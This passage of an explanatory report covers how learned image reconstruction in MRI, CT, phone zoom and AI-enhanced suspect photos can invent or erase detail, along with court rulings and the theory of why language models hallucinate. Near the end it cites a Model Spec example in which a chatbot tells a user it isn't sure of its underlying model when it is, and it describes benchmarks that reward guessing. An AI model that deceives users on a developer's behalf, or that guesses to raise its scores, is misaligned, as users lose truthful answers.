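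All six readers raised fewer false alarms with the newer software. For metastases, the reduction per patient was statistically significant for only one reader. The share of lesions found did not change significantly for any reader in either study. A combined score that also accounts for readers' confidence improved from 0.797 to 0.842 for metastases and from 0.645 to 0.690 for microbleeds. Both improvements were significant.

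These are better tests than a comparison of image quality. Each pair of images came from the same raw data, so a difference in scanning can't explain the result. In the microbleed study, a separate, more sensitive type of scan was used to identify the real microbleeds. If the newer software had often invented convincing lesions, the readers would probably have reported more false ones.

But the older software was also a learned method. The studies show that one learned reconstruction can be better than another, but not whether either is better than a conventional one. Reader 1 also found fewer of the 14 largest metastases with the newer software (11) than with the older (13). That difference could easily be chance, and 47 patients are too few to rule out a rare but serious error.

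Canon's newer software also had less missing data to fill in than the challenge finalists. It removes noise, enlarges the k-space grid threefold by adding zeros around the edge, and uses a second network to remove the ripples this causes. The metastasis scans had an acceleration factor of 2.49, and several coils helped make up for the skipped lines. Fewer false alarms at that factor don't contradict the false vessels at a factor of 4 or the unacceptable images at 8.

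*Deep Learning-Based Signal Amplification of T1-Weighted Single-Dose Images Improves Metastasis Detection* (2025) tested a related technique, a network that makes a scan taken with one dose of contrast agent look as if the patient had received two. The network changes contrast and does not fill in skipped k-space lines. With the amplified images, one group of readers found 70.3% of metastases, up from 58.2%. Readers also reported somewhat more false lesions, although that increase was not significant.

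### Attempts to reduce false structures

DynamicDPS, a 2025 research method, tries to correct errors in a network's output. The network first turns a poor scan, such as one from a low-field scanner, into a sharper image. A diffusion model then refines this image while repeatedly comparing it with the original data. The diffusion model learns what brain images look like in general, so it does not inherit the first network's biases in converting poor scans to good ones. In tests on low-field MRI, the method produced fewer false structures and allowed more accurate estimates of tissue volumes.

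In the null space, however, the method only replaces one network's guess with another's. The second guess may be better if its network was trained on more varied brains, but a better estimate of a tissue's total volume doesn't show that the reconstruction has preserved a small lesion.

A hospital can also keep some conventional sequences in each examination. Some of the radiologists behind *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* favour this mixture because they worry that learned reconstruction could hide disease, though they saw no clear example of it. They suggest using learned reconstruction for T2-weighted images and conventional scanning for STIR images, which suppress the signal from fat. The conventional sequences take longer, but they give radiologists more measurements for checking a suspicious finding, as the other sequences did for the false bright areas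 in the temporal lobes.

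## False and missing structures in learned CT reconstruction

If a hospital doubts an MRI image that a network reconstructed, it can run another sequence in a few minutes, but another CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Software can instead reconstruct the same CT data with and without a network, and several studies have done this to separate the network's effect from the scan's.

### What each CT task leaves to the prior

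Developers use networks to remove noise from low-dose scans, to reconstruct scans from few angles and to raise the resolution of finished images.

Low-dose readings are noisier because X-ray photons arrive at random. If a detector receives 10,000 photons on average, the count typically varies by 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose, it receives 2,500 and the count varies by 50, or 2%. The traditional reconstruction method, filtered back projection, sharpens the readings from each angle and spreads them back across the image. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) explains that this sharpening amplifies the noise. Most modern scanners instead use iterative reconstruction, which reduces noise with hand-written statistical models.

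GE's TrueFidelity is a learned reconstruction method. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Low-Dose CT Image Quality Using Deep Learning Reconstruction*, its developers trained a network to predict high-dose images from low-dose versions of the same images. To do this, the network has to separate faint differences caused by tissue from those caused by noise.

A CT scan taken from only a few angles leaves much of the image unrecorded, so the prior has to fill a large null space. Raising the resolution fourfold in each direction means supplying 15 of every 16 pixels.

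### How a network can erase a lesion or draw one from noise

CT images show brightness in Hounsfield units (HU), where water is 0 and air is −1,000. Suppose a program examines 100,000 small patches of liver, 1,000 of which contain a lesion 20 HU darker than healthy tissue. Noise in the average brightness of a patch has a standard deviation of about 5 HU at full dose and 10 HU at a quarter of the dose. For each patch, the program displays either a lesion or healthy tissue, whichever is more probable.

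Because lesions are rare, the program shows one only when the evidence is strong. A patch has to be 15.7 HU darker than normal at full dose, and 33 HU darker at quarter dose.

| | Full dose | Quarter dose |
|---|---|---|
| Real lesions shown | 803 | 97 |
| Real lesions erased | 197 | 903 |
| False lesions drawn | 81 | 48 |

At the lower dose, the program erases a typical lesion as noise. Occasionally noise darkens a healthy patch by more than 33 HU, and the program turns it into a clean lesion. A network trained to minimize squared error would make lesions fade instead. If a patch measured 20 HU too dark, the network would show it as 19.4 HU too dark at full dose, but only 1.4 HU too dark at a quarter of the dose. A program that draws posterior samples would show about 1,000 lesions at either dose, but far more of them would be false at the lower dose.

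Real networks also use the surrounding anatomy, and higher-contrast lesions are at risk as well as faint ones. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted artificial lesions into real low-dose images. They measured how well a mathematical observer, given each lesion's appearance, detected the lesions before and after denoising. For lesions with a contrast of 160 HU, the highest tested, denoising made detection worse in all 27 runs. A radiologist who has to search the whole image may gain more from lower noise than this observer did.

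### Scans from few angles

*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) compared a small denoising network with total variation, a classical penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Like the unrolled MRI networks described earlier, the learned method alternated between correcting the image against the scan data and passing it through the network. The test simulated scans of real CT slices from 40 patients, using 30, 60 or 120 angles and three doses.

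The two methods had similar accuracy, with the network ranging from 0.93 decibels worse to 0.33 decibels better. Yet inserted lesions were easier to detect in the network's images in all nine conditions, and the difference was significant in six. The network never significantly outperformed filtered back projection at lesion detection. On small images of handwritten digits with moderate noise, the network was about 3.4 decibels more accurate than total variation, but lesions were harder to detect in its images. Accuracy scores therefore underrated the network for lesion detection in the first comparison and overrated it in the second.

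The network also produced more false detail when the images differed from its training data, with 0.43 false lesion-like blobs per image, compared with 0.03 for total variation. These images were tiny and synthetic, and 40 CT slices are too few to measure a rare error. Even if none of those slices had contained a false lesion, the true rate could have been as high as about 7%.

Kc and colleagues examined a more advanced method that combines a network with the physics of CT to reconstruct images from only 36 angles. Working with a medical officer, they confirmed several errors by comparing the images with the full scan. The method had altered the bowel, smoothed its inner wall, added dark bands and blurred the divisions between muscles. The errors were hard to see without the full scan.

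### Two loops of bowel instead of one

The CT image described earlier, in which one continuous loop of bowel became two, came from a super-resolution network. Kc and colleagues shrank ordinary CT images to a quarter of their width and height, so that each remaining pixel covered about 1.9 millimetres instead of 0.48. They trained a generative adversarial network on six patients to restore the original size. For each image, the training minimised

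‖true image − output‖² − 0.001 · log D(output)

Here D(output) is a second network's estimate of the probability that the output is a real full-resolution scan. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards realism.

The researchers then tested the network on a seventh patient. In one image, it split the bowel and added a structure resembling plaque. Both errors became clear only by comparison with the original.

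In another image, the network made some fat as dark as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where it should not be, so this error could affect a diagnosis.

A second network scored higher on standard measures of image quality (39.9 decibels versus 36.7 on familiar images) but made similar errors. The researchers' automatic comparison of small patches also flagged more errors when the scanner's software had applied a sharper filter than the one used for the training images. For the first network, the share of flagged patches rose from 3.7% to 6.5%.

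The experiment shows that such errors can happen, but with only one test patient it can't show how often. The researchers also made the small images from finished scans without adding noise, which is not how a scanner loses resolution. Networks that raise CT resolution have nevertheless reached the market. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported in April that the FDA had cleared GE's True Definition DL, which Kc and colleagues did not test.

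### Liver lesions at lower doses

In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions at standard-dose and reduced-dose*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 cancer patients three times in quick succession after one injection of contrast agent. They reconstructed each scan with iterative reconstruction and with TrueFidelity at its highest strength. Two radiologists searched the images without knowing the dose or the software. A third radiologist had identified 348 real lesions of up to 20 millimetres, using the standard-dose scans and the patients' earlier and later images. A lesion counted as detected if at least one reader gave it an intermediate or higher probability.

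| | Standard dose | Medium dose (54%) | Low dose (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions detected, iterative | 83.0% | 63.8% | 57.8% |
| Lesions detected, learned | 83.0% | 65.2% | 58.9% |
| False lesions marked, iterative | 25 | 15 | 24 |
| False lesions marked, learned | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Noise in the liver, iterative | 11.2 HU | 13.5 HU | 15.4 HU |
| Noise in the liver, learned | 7.0 HU | 8.1 HU | 8.8 HU |

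Low-dose images from learned reconstruction had less noise than standard-dose images from iterative reconstruction, but readers found far fewer lesions in them. A hospital that chose its dose by how clean the images looked would set it too low. Small lesions accounted for most of the loss. For lesions of up to 10 millimetres, detection fell from 79.4% with standard-dose iterative images to 45.1% with low-dose learned images. For larger lesions, it fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

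The network probably didn't cause this decline, because detection fell just as much with iterative reconstruction. The lower dose is the more likely cause. Timing may also have contributed, since the standard-dose scan came first and the liver was about 6 HU dimmer in the later scans. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, had already found that iterative reconstruction could not maintain detection after a modest dose cut.

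The false lesions are also poor evidence of invented detail. Readers reported a similar number with both methods, and some were blood vessels, bile ducts or patches of fat mistaken for lesions.

Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, compared deep learning reconstruction at reduced dose with filtered back projection at standard dose. According to Njølstad and colleagues, detection of lesions of up to 5 millimetres fell from 96.9% to 72.3%. Because the study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, it can't show how much of that fall came from the network.

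### Studies that found better detection

*Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared TrueFidelity, a deep learning method, with iterative reconstruction on the same scans of 121 patients. Two radiologists counted up to ten metastases per patient. The senior radiologist counted 733 with TrueFidelity at its highest strength and 686 with iterative reconstruction. The junior radiologist counted 686 and 673, which was not a significant difference.

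A higher count could include false lesions, especially as every patient in the study had metastases. The researchers therefore reviewed the 12 patients in whom both readers had counted more lesions with TrueFidelity. A third radiologist agreed in ten cases, and other scans confirmed 14 extra metastases with a median size of 7 millimetres. The researchers did not verify the rest of the senior reader's extra lesions.

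In one patient, however, both readers missed an 11-millimetre metastasis on the TrueFidelity images but found it on the iterative ones, and a later MRI confirmed it. The published images mark the metastasis in both versions, so the network seems to have made it harder to notice without removing it completely.

Njølstad and colleagues used the same product at the same strength and found no such benefit at standard dose. One possible reason is that Kanan and colleagues used slices half as thick. Thinner slices are noisier, so a denoiser has more to improve.

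Researchers can rarely be sure they know about every lesion in a patient. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using nine 3D-printed models of a patient's neck. Eight contained a round lesion 1 centimetre across and 30 HU darker than its surroundings. Thirteen radiologists each read 936 images, made at six radiation doses.

The researchers scored detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random image with a lesion as more suspicious than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The AUC was 0.724 with Canon's learned method, 0.696 with iterative reconstruction and 0.671 with filtered back projection. Readers also located lesions more accurately with the learned method, so they were not simply reporting more lesions.

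This is good evidence that a learned method can help readers find faint lesions. But all nine models had the same anatomy, and the readers knew they were looking for a single round lesion of a given size. The study couldn't show what the network would do with a lesion of another shape or with unusual anatomy.

### Suspected strokes

*Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 emergency patients with suspected stroke. Later MRI scans showed a stroke in 50 and none in the other 50. Two radiology residents and two neuroradiologists read each CT scan twice, once with iterative reconstruction and once with ClariCT.AI, a commercial denoising network.

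The residents did better with the network, with an AUC of 0.888 instead of 0.844. The neuroradiologists did worse, with 0.857 instead of 0.911. Both changes were statistically significant for the pairs of readers, but not for any reader alone. The individual ratings suggest why the two groups differed:

| | Strokes rated "no lesion", iterative | Strokes rated "no lesion", learned | Stroke-free patients rated probable stroke, iterative | Stroke-free patients rated probable stroke, learned |
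|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Resident 2 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuroradiologist 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuroradiologist 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

All four readers suspected strokes more often with the learned images. This helped the residents, who had missed many strokes. The neuroradiologists missed no fewer strokes than before and raised more false alarms.

One false alarm involved a 79-year-old woman with slurred speech. None of the four readers saw a stroke on the iterative image, but on the learned image three thought a stroke was possible and the fourth thought it was probable. MRI scans within 30 minutes and again four days later showed no stroke. Kim and colleagues believe that the network had made old damage in the brain easier to see. If so, the readers misjudged the age of a real feature. Habit may have contributed, because the neuroradiologists, who had at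 least ten years' experience, may have learned to judge fresh strokes on images where old damage looks fainter. Kim and colleagues did not test either explanation. They recommend that experienced readers also look at the conventional images.

The false alarms matter more when fewer patients have strokes. Half of the patients in this study had a stroke. If only one in ten did, the second neuroradiologist's ratings imply that, with the learned images, 18 more strokes per 1,000 patients would be rated probable, but there would also be 144 more false alarms.

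### Reports on products in clinical use

GE's TrueFidelity was the first CT reconstruction software based on a deep network that the FDA cleared, and Canon's product followed two months later, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. The clearance file, reproduced in Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* (2019), says that GE tested the software on phantoms (artificial test objects) and on data from 60 past patients. Nine radiologists, three for each case, rated the image quality and compared the noise and sharpness with those of iterative reconstruction. In another evaluation, a radiologist reviewed images of faint and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis and found the images good enough for diagnosis. GE reported "no new hazards", but the file doesn't describe any count of lesions that the network added to or removed from patients' images.

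There appears to be no published case of a cleared CT product drawing a lesion where the patient had none. In 2025, Granstedt and colleagues cited the false cartilage damage in the hip MRI described earlier as their clinical example of a false structure. Their CT example was the research network that split the bowel. Qurashi warns that learned CT methods can invent structures or suppress subtle ones, particularly at very low doses or strong settings, but the warning is general and does not describe a patient harmed by a product. The closest documented cases are the missed 11-millimetre metastasis and the false stroke alarm, and neither shows a network creating a lesion from nothing.

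Official incident reports can't provide an error rate for any one CT product. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists 1,250 reports about CT devices from 2021 to early 2026, of which 16 concern an "Image Display Error/Artifact". Its list of common problems has no category for false anatomy, and its totals combine learned reconstruction with scanners, analysis software and robots that guide needles.

A doctor who believes a false lesion is real has no reason to report an error. Finding the error usually requires a second reconstruction of the same scan, and hospitals do not always keep the raw data needed to make one. Kanan and colleagues had to exclude scans for which the raw data or one of the reconstructions had been lost.

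## Enhanced photographs in phones, policing and courts

A phone that zooms in on a distant tower and a network that sharpens a small CT image both add pixels that no sensor recorded. An invented window in a holiday photograph harms nobody, but when the photograph shows a suspect or a shooting, people may act on the invented detail.

### What a phone's zoom adds

A phone magnifies beyond its optical zoom by cropping the image. Google's Pixel 10 Pro has a 48-megapixel sensor behind a 5x zoom lens. At 100x, the picture comes from a patch one-twentieth of the sensor's width and height, which holds about 120,000 pixels, as many as a 400-by-300 image.

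The phone can first collect more real data by taking several frames and merging them. Averaging ten frames cuts random noise to about a third. Small hand movements also help, because each frame then samples slightly different points. Suppose three neighbouring points have brightnesses of 2, 8 and 0, and each sensor pixel covers two points. One frame records 2 + 8 = 10, and a frame shifted by one point records 8 + 0 = 8. If the third point is clearly black sky, the software can work out the other two, because the extra frame has shrunk the null space. Merging can't bring back detail that the lens blurs away in every frame, so the phone needs a learned model to fill it in.

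Samsung (2023) described both steps for photographs of the moon. At 25x zoom or more, its Galaxy phones merge more than ten frames. If a setting called Scene Optimizer is on and a network trained on the moon's phases detects the moon, a second learned program, the "detail enhancement engine", then removes the remaining noise and sharpens the details. Users can switch Scene Optimizer off.

Samsung published this explanation after an embarrassing test. A Reddit user called ibreakphotos used a Samsung phone to photograph an artificially blurred picture of the moon, and the result contained detail that the blurred picture lacked, according to BusinessGhana's *Samsung responds to fake Moon controversy*. SamMobile's *How many engineers does it take* reports a defence by the video channel Techisode TV that depends on how the user blurred the picture.

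Gaussian blur, the usual kind, weakens fine detail without completely erasing it, so software can partly reverse it, to an extent that depends on the strength of the blur. With a standard deviation of 5 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 29% of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep only 0.7%. A difference of 100 grey levels between the finer stripes shrinks to less than one level, and rounding hides most of what is left, so software has to use a prior to fill in detail that fine.

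The model's prior is unusually good for the real moon, because the moon always shows nearly the same face to Earth and typical detail is therefore close to correct. The added texture would mislead an astronomer looking for a fresh crater, but hardly anyone else. Samsung said it was working to reduce confusion between the real moon and pictures of it. That would address the problem shown by the Reddit test without changing how the phone processes photos of the real moon.

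Google's zoom covers far more subjects, so its prior is less reliable. Pixel phones merge frames for zooms up to 30x. Since the Pixel 10 Pro in 2025, the Pro models have also used a generative model for higher zooms. According to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, the latest version reaches 120x and rebuilds the distant image with "new, detail-rich pixels". Google recommends the 2025 version for wildlife, landmarks and landscapes. Android Authority called an early sample, a passenger jet at 100x, the worst it had seen. The jet had very thin wings and an engine that wasn't attached to the wing.

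Google does not let the model redraw people. The Verge found that when the software detects a person, it enhances only their surroundings, so a photograph can contain invented detail in the background but not in the face. The model can still redraw small print, which Droid Life warns usually turns into blobs. Blobs are safer than the sharp, false digits from the Xerox scanners. Google labels the zoomed photographs "edited with AI tools".

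### Why an enlarged face is one of many

Google's caution about faces has a mathematical basis. Suppose a security camera records a face in 16 by 16 pixels and a program enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024. In greyscale, the small picture has 256 numbers and the large one has 1,048,576, so the program produces 4,096 pixels for each original one. If each original pixel is the average of the 64-by-64 block that replaces it, there are more than a million independent ways to change the large face without altering the small one.

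Many of those changes affect who the person looks like. Suppose the program adds a dark mole, 8 by 8 pixels and 50 grey levels darker than the skin. This lowers the average of its block by only 0.8 of a level, and making the rest of the block 0.8 of a level brighter cancels the difference. The face passes a data-consistency check with or without the mole. The program can also change the exact line of an eyelid or a lip and still pass the check.

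The small picture is still useful as evidence. Investigators can shrink a candidate's photograph to 16 by 16 pixels and compare it with the recording. If the pose and lighting are similar, a clear mismatch can help to exclude that person. A match does not identify them, because anyone else who would look the same at that size remains a possible candidate.

A mask hides even more, because the camera records nothing of the skin behind it. Any mouth and chin of roughly the right size would fit.

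### Altered pictures of suspects and officers

In September 2025, after somebody shot and killed the activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah, the FBI released two photographs of a person of interest. Some people found them too blurry and ran them through AI tools. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports that the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the results as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and users shared it more than 1,000 times. The tool had added a watch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs and distorted the flag on the man's shirt.

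The office later added a warning that AI enhancement may distort glasses and shirt designs and make skin look waxy, but it declined to delete the picture. The shape of the man's face matters much more than his shirt for recognising him.

The picture continued to mislead people after an arrest. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* traced it to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. When the authorities released a mugshot, people compared it with altered versions of the FBI photographs and argued that police had the wrong man, citing differences in the nose, mouth and chin that Grok had created.

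Some people defend such images as modern police sketches, but Jim Bueermann, a former police chief interviewed by FOX 13 News, rejects the comparison. He expects false tips to waste investigators' time, and worries that people will hesitate to call if the man they suspect doesn't look like the popular fake. A sketch can also be wrong, but it looks like a drawing, whereas the sheriff's office mistook the AI picture for a better photograph.

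In January 2026 a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked Grok to remove the officer's mask, and it invented a face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the image spread together with a name. Two men with that name who had nothing to do with the shooting received angry messages. One published a Minnesota newspaper, and the other owned a gun shop in Missouri. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) points out that the shop owner resembled the invented face. Meta removed the shop owner's personal Facebook account and quickly rejected an appeal.

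Nobody has established where the name came from, so the picture may not have started the rumour, but the resemblance probably made it more convincing. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details", so an image can be clear and still useless for identifying anyone.

Even obvious errors can go uncorrected. Goldhamer and Chopra (2026) report in *'Misrepresent reality'* that an AI-enhanced frame from video of another shooting in Minneapolis reached the floor of the US Senate later that month, although one of the agents in it had no head.

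In September 2026, the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, took down an AI-altered image that the office had posted to identify people connected to a break-in at a speedway. According to Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, the office will no longer enhance suspect photographs with AI.

### Washington v. Puloka

In a trial, the other side can challenge an enhanced image before the jury sees it. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* calls *Washington v. Puloka* the first major ruling on AI-enhanced video. The case arose from a shooting at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, that killed three people. Puloka, charged with murder, claimed self-defence. A witness had filmed about ten seconds on an iPhone and shared the clip on Snapchat. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that the defence's expert,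 Brian Racherbaeumer, enhanced seven videos, and that the defence planned to show at least the iPhone clip.

Racherbaeumer ran the clip through Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, to deal with its low resolution and motion blur, and then processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. According to the summary of the testimony in CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he was a film-maker with about 30 years' experience of video and openly said he had no forensic training. He did not know what videos the developers had used to train the Topaz program, whether it contained generative AI, or whether forensic analysts used it.

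The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. Fredericks said that Topaz had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, by a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. He said it had also changed the shape and colour of objects and removed traces of compression. Compressed video stores some frames in full and predicts others from their neighbours. Analysts need to know which is which to judge how far to trust a detail, and Fredericks could no longer tell from the enhanced version.

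Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. Washington uses the Frye test, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. The defence could point to Topaz's wide use in film-making, but, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains, the judge held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts. They had not accepted or peer-reviewed the tool and could not reproduce its results. The judge also found that the video failed the state's rules on reliability and unfair prejudice. In the ruling, which Gizmodo quotes, he objected to "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

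The judge also feared that the video would muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a long "trial within a trial" about the software. Excluding it did limited harm to the defence, because the defence's other expert could work from the original clip. Topaz Labs itself strongly advises against using its software for forensic or legal purposes, according to NBC News's *Washington state judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video as evidence*.

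This decision came from one trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it. It also doesn't rule out learned enhancement in future, because the main objection under Frye would disappear if forensic analysts tested a program and came to accept it.

### Where conventional enhancement differs

Forensic analysts have enlarged images for decades, and conventional enlargement to the same size adds as many pixels as Topaz did. If a sixteenfold increase in pixels were enough to exclude a video, courts would also have to exclude many ordinary enlargements.

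The simplest conventional way to enlarge an image, nearest neighbour, copies each pixel into a block. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, so a fourfold enlargement puts 40, 60 and 80 between pixels of 20 and 100. Bicubic interpolation uses more of the surrounding pixels and can overshoot. In a row of 20, 20, 20 and 100, a common version puts 15 halfway between the second and third pixels, which is darker than any of the four original pixels. Conventional methods can therefore also invent detail, such as this faint dark fringe beside a bright edge.

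But anyone with the original can recalculate that 15 and explain the fringe to a jury, because the number comes from a published formula and nearby pixels in the same recording. A learned program also uses recordings of other people and places. If the clip shows a dark smudge in someone's hand, the program may replace it with a phone or a gun because the smudge resembles one in its training data.

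The court in Puloka relied partly on the fact that analysts could not reproduce Topaz's output. Reproducibility is a weak test by itself, because a program can draw the same false gun every time. A court needs to know how often the program makes the relevant kind of mistake on similar footage. The typical errors of conventional methods, especially nearest neighbour, are blocks and blur, which jurors can see.

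The distinction is harder to apply when a phone has enhanced the picture before saving it. A witness may then have no unenhanced original to give to the court.

### Proposed federal rules

In US federal courts, Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would apply to an expert like Racherbaeumer, but it does not clearly apply when someone without expertise runs a program and brings the output to court.

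The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony if the same output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The party offering it would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as validation studies that show a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether others can reproduce the output, which are useful questions to ask about an enhanced video.

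A second draft, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to present evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is keeping this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with the problem.

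Neither rule is close to taking effect. Public comments on Rule 707 were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee decided to revise it and consult experts in the autumn instead of advancing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

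The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that existing rules can handle experts' AI tools and that the gap concerns other witnesses. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he proposes a solution based on hearsay, the rule that restricts second-hand statements. Furman's committee thought that rule probably wouldn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin adds that the states haven't agreed on a solution either.

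Neither draft rule fits a zoomed phone photograph well. A witness who photographs a distant car at 100x will offer the result as an ordinary photograph, not as machine-generated opinion, so Rule 707 might not apply. Under Rule 901(c), the other side would need evidence that AI had fabricated part of the picture. Google's "edited with AI tools" label could help if it is still attached to the file, but it would not show which parts of the car the model had invented.

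## Invented text in writing assistants and speech transcription

A zoomed photograph starts from light that reached the lens, but a writing assistant may start from a one-line request, and the model has to supply whatever the request leaves open. A large language model learns from a huge collection of text which words tend to follow which, and it responds with likely text. When a user asks for a story about a sailor, it rightly makes up a name, a ship and a storm. It may also give an author, a journal and a year for an article that doesn't exist when the user asks for a reference on sailors' diseases.

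*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is helpful, but if a program makes up the whole sentence, the sentence is almost certainly false.

### Sincere assertion and performance

A sincere assertion is a statement the speaker puts forward as true. In a performance, such as a story, a role-play or a speech for one side of a debate, both speaker and listener understand that the speaker isn't doing this. The same sentence giving an invented dosage is harmless in a novel but dangerous in a patient's notes.

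Two AI companies have published documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents allow the models to make statements as part of a performance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Anthropic calls statements made in a performance "performative assertions". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples.

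The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models that, by default, they should not lie. In one example, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the approved reply invents an unemployment rate of 2.3% and attributes it to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI explains, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth."

Under the October version, users and developers can override the honesty rule only with explicit instructions, so a request for a biography doesn't give the model permission to invent a birthplace. But the person who gives permission isn't always the person who reads the answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company builds a chatbot on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect questions about the underlying model. If a user asks, the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure, even though the user expects the truth.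 OpenAI allows this reply because developers' instructions outrank users', but it warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies.

Drafts are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks for a job application letter without describing any previous work, and the model writes "I have eight years of experience in logistics". The user knows, or should know, that the model made this up, but the employer will read it as a sincere claim. A placeholder such as "[number] years" lets the model finish the letter without inventing the fact, and the user is unlikely to leave the placeholder in by accident.

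### Why a calibrated model produces false facts

Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts text well must produce false statements even if all its training data is true. The main condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if, on average, the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Like realism in images, calibration is a property of a program's outputs as a whole.

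Suppose the training data consist of a million posts about who ate what and where, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears in no other post. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts seen exactly once is close to the share of future posts that will state a fact missing from the data. Here that is about 20%.
2. A calibrated model therefore devotes about 20% of its statements to facts that it has never seen.
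3. Nothing in the data reveals which unseen lunches really happened, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

The simplest version of the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

false statements ≥ M − c − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, c is the model's miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of true facts to plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. With perfect calibration and a million plausible falsehoods for each fact, the minimum in this example is 20% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 19.3%.

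The proof also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, the correction grows with the training set until the bound is useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that receive prompts and can respond "I don't know".

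Kalai and Vempala say that the result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite their paper's title. It doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Most books and articles are among these facts, because authors and libraries list them repeatedly. The invented references that chatbots are notorious for therefore need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity. Looking titles up in a database could prevent them.

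A model can also give up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a fixed list, uses a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text badly. Developers make a milder version of this tradeoff in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a different claim, that every language model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but prove that enough good training data can make such failures as rare as one likes. It may be impossible to collect enough data for one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

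### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model asked for a stranger's birthday scores better on average by guessing, even though a random guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they tend to favour models that guess.

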